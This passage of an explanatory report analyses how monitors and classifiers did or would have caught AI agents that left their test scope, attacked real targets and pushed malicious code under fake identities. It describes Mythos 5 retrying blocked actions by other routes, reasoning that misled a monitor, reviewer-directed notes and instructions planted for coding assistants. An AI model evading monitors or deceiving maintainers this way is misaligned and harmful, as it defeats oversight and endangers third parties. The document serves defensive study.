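Anthropic built the new live monitors after the incidents. According to its August post on its security changes, they look for a model that aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or that unexpectedly reaches the internet. They block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a human. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is encouraging but not surprising, since Anthropic designed them with this kind of failure in mind.

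Automated monitors might have done worse on the AISI run. That agent had permission to use the internet and did not try to escape its sandbox, so a monitor checking for unauthorised internet access or escape attempts could have let it continue. To catch it, a monitor would have had to treat writing to a stranger on GitHub as out of bounds.

The cyber classifiers flag hacking of any kind, including the instructions for the exercise, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the public internet. Because a single flag is enough to end a session, the classifiers would have prevented the incidents only by stopping the exercises altogether. They are therefore much more useful for protecting the public from ordinary customers' agents.

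Auto mode's classifier is more selective and lets the agent continue after a denial. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, which the classifier also blocked. Anthropic saw only fairly simple workarounds and thinks the classifier would have broadly succeeded, but it did not run enough tests to estimate how often Mythos 5 would get past a block.

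The percentages can mislead, because an attack is a chain of steps. A monitor that denies half of an agent's actions may stop the attack completely if it blocks an essential step, or achieve little if the agent can finish with the remaining steps. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue, which helps only if a user is there to answer.

The classifier may have done poorly on the internal research model because testers had told it not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. That model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise. A monitor told to tolerate hacking also needs a way to recognise when the hacking has reached the wrong computer.

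#### The monitor that Mythos 5 persuaded

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. It consists of another Claude model, Opus 4.8, instructed to look mainly for catastrophic sabotage, followed by a second filter. It probably would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated this description as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

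The monitor could therefore recognise the attack, but the extra information made it worse at doing so. The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff in July.

### Why a monitor can inherit the agent's errors

Suppose a bank requires a manager to approve every loan, but the manager reads only the loan officer's summary. If the officer has mistaken a fraudster for an honest customer, the summary will describe an honest customer, and the manager will approve the loan without assessing the customer independently.

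A monitor that accepts an agent's description of its surroundings is in the same position as the manager. Suppose an agent attacks real targets in 10 of 1,000 runs because it has concluded that they are simulated. A monitor that assesses the targets independently and misses one attack in ten would let one of those runs through. A monitor that relies on the agent's description would let all ten through, and adding a second or third monitor that does the same would not catch any of them.

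Developers often use several layers of protection because they expect each layer to fail sometimes. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether AI safety techniques are independent or share failures. The offline monitor and Mythos 5 shared a failure. The monitor could fail in this way even if the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone, because a sincere error in the reasoning is as persuasive as a lie.

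Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning could make future models harder to monitor. The July run somewhat supports this worry, because a monitor that believed the agent's notes about "personas" could have read the false endorsement as a move in a game.

#### Reading the reasoning and ignoring it

Hiding the reasoning from the offline monitor would have helped in one incident but would not solve the problem, because the same monitor needed the reasoning in the incident with the internal research model. There, it raised a flag only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The commands and results alone did not trigger a flag, perhaps because it was hard to tell from them that anyone had been harmed.

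Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would have flagged all three incidents. This seems worth trying, although three incidents is a small sample and the second pass would add cost and false alarms. Anthropic already runs an additional offline classifier for such incidents and is working on making the original monitor harder to persuade.

Testers can also have the monitor check whether a machine is on the list of permitted targets. This check doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, whereas judging whether an action is harmful requires a view on whether the target is real. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of the exercise and to end any run that goes beyond it. The monitor must have the correct scope, however. In July, AISI gave some agents the wrong prompt, and a monitor working from the same prompt would have enforced the wrong limits.

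The reasoning is also useful only as long as training doesn't make it misleading. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour. To reduce this risk, Anthropic modified the version of its live monitor that runs during training. It also tries not to train on the chain of thought, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

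In February, Anthropic saw another sign that training can teach a model to tailor its output to whoever checks it. Mythos Preview had begun adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. The notes were not necessarily deceptive, but any monitor that reads an agent's output also reads whatever the agent has written for the monitor.

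#### Summaries of the reasoning

A summary puts another model between the agent and the monitor. The Record reported that the summarising model appeared to refuse its task in July. This could have served as a warning if a program had been searching the summaries for refusals, but not a dependable one, since the model soon resumed its work.

In their later simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues used 500 Mythos 5 runs with summarised reasoning to count what the model did, and ran 100 more with the full reasoning to study how it explained its actions. A company that receives only summaries can likewise treat them as a rough guide to the agent's plans and check its actions in the logs.

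#### Acting on an alert

Correct alerts help only if someone acts on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed signs that its agents were behaving suspiciously. AISI's staff, by contrast, acted on the Tor alert within minutes. Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training tasks, and the company is now tightening its rules for dismissing such warnings.

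### What projects and companies can do

The July attack failed because people examined the code, so helping reviewers do this is probably the most valuable measure for a busy project. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the software company Datadog describe a system for detecting malicious contributions among nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, far more than a security team could read closely. Datadog found malicious pull requests and issues from an AI agent called hackerbot-claw in two of its public repositories. This is evidence that screening can work against an agent, though a company can't count the attacks it doesn't find.

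An AI reviewer has its own weaknesses. The July agent planted instructions for coding assistants, and hackerbot-claw was designed to target projects that use such assistants. A screening tool should therefore not be able to merge code or run it on an important machine. It should also judge the code before reading the discussion, so that it doesn't start from the contributor's explanation.

#### Check identity separately from content

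A contributor's history doesn't reliably show who they are. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent using the name "Kai Gritun", whose GitHub account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of its creation. Maintainers merged several of them. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer its services for pay, citing the merged requests as proof of its competence.

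*Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recommends requiring secure logins tied to a verified identity instead of trusting accounts for their age or supporters. This would have made it much harder to invent Lena Brandt. It would also exclude contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and someone would have to check identity documents. The recommendation is one practitioner's opinion and isn't based on a trial.

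A verified name doesn't make code safe either, since real people can write malware and criminals can steal accounts. Projects would do better to require identity checks before they let someone approve or publish code, and to keep accepting bug reports and warnings from anyone. Demir, the only person telling the truth, was also a stranger to myNetwork, so a maintainer who ignored all strangers would have ignored Demir too.

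#### Count only independent endorsements

A simple rule is to count approvals only from people the maintainers knew before the request arrived, because an author can endorse the code from a second account. Maintainers can set a lower threshold for warnings, because a false warning takes up some of their time, while a false endorsement can lead to a merge.

The drawback is that the project will discount honest users who have tested a change and want to help. A volunteer who works alone may have no known reviewer to ask, and would have to find one or leave the request open for longer.

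*Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* also suggests watching for an unusual number of new identities that support one disputed request. That might expose a large campaign, but the July agent used only one supporting account in the thread, which would hardly stand out. Support for the stricter rule comes mostly from the logic of counting evidence, along with Demir's experience of how persuasive two voices can be.

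#### Keep records out of the agent's reach

Searching stored transcripts is the measure with the best evidence, because AISI and Anthropic both discovered unsanctioned actions this way. However, Anthropic's first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, missed the fourth incident.

A small project may need only a saved copy of any suspicious code, but a company's archives can be expensive to search. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for a Claude model to review. Logs can also contain passwords and private messages, so they need protection. They usually reveal an attack after it has happened, which helps investigators but may be too late for the victim.

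#### Require approval for messages to outsiders

A company can let an agent work freely on internal systems but hold every email, comment and pull request to outsiders until a person approves it. In July, this would have meant someone at AISI checking the agent's messages before they reached the maintainer. The agent took many actions over 34.5 hours, but relatively few in the main run were messages to people, so one person could probably have read every message.

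Besides the message, the approver should see the proposed code, the account the agent is using and the task it is supposed to be doing. The pull request looked like a routine fix for a crash, and someone who read only the description might have approved it. At AISI, knowing the task would have been enough to make the approver ask why an agent on a simulated network was writing to a real developer.

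Requiring a person to approve every message would remove most of the benefit of an agent that answers thousands of customers a day. A company could require approval only for messages that go to new recipients or contain attachments or code. Even then, people who approve hundreds of harmless messages tend to stop reading them carefully, and nobody has published a test of how well tired reviewers catch a deceptive agent.
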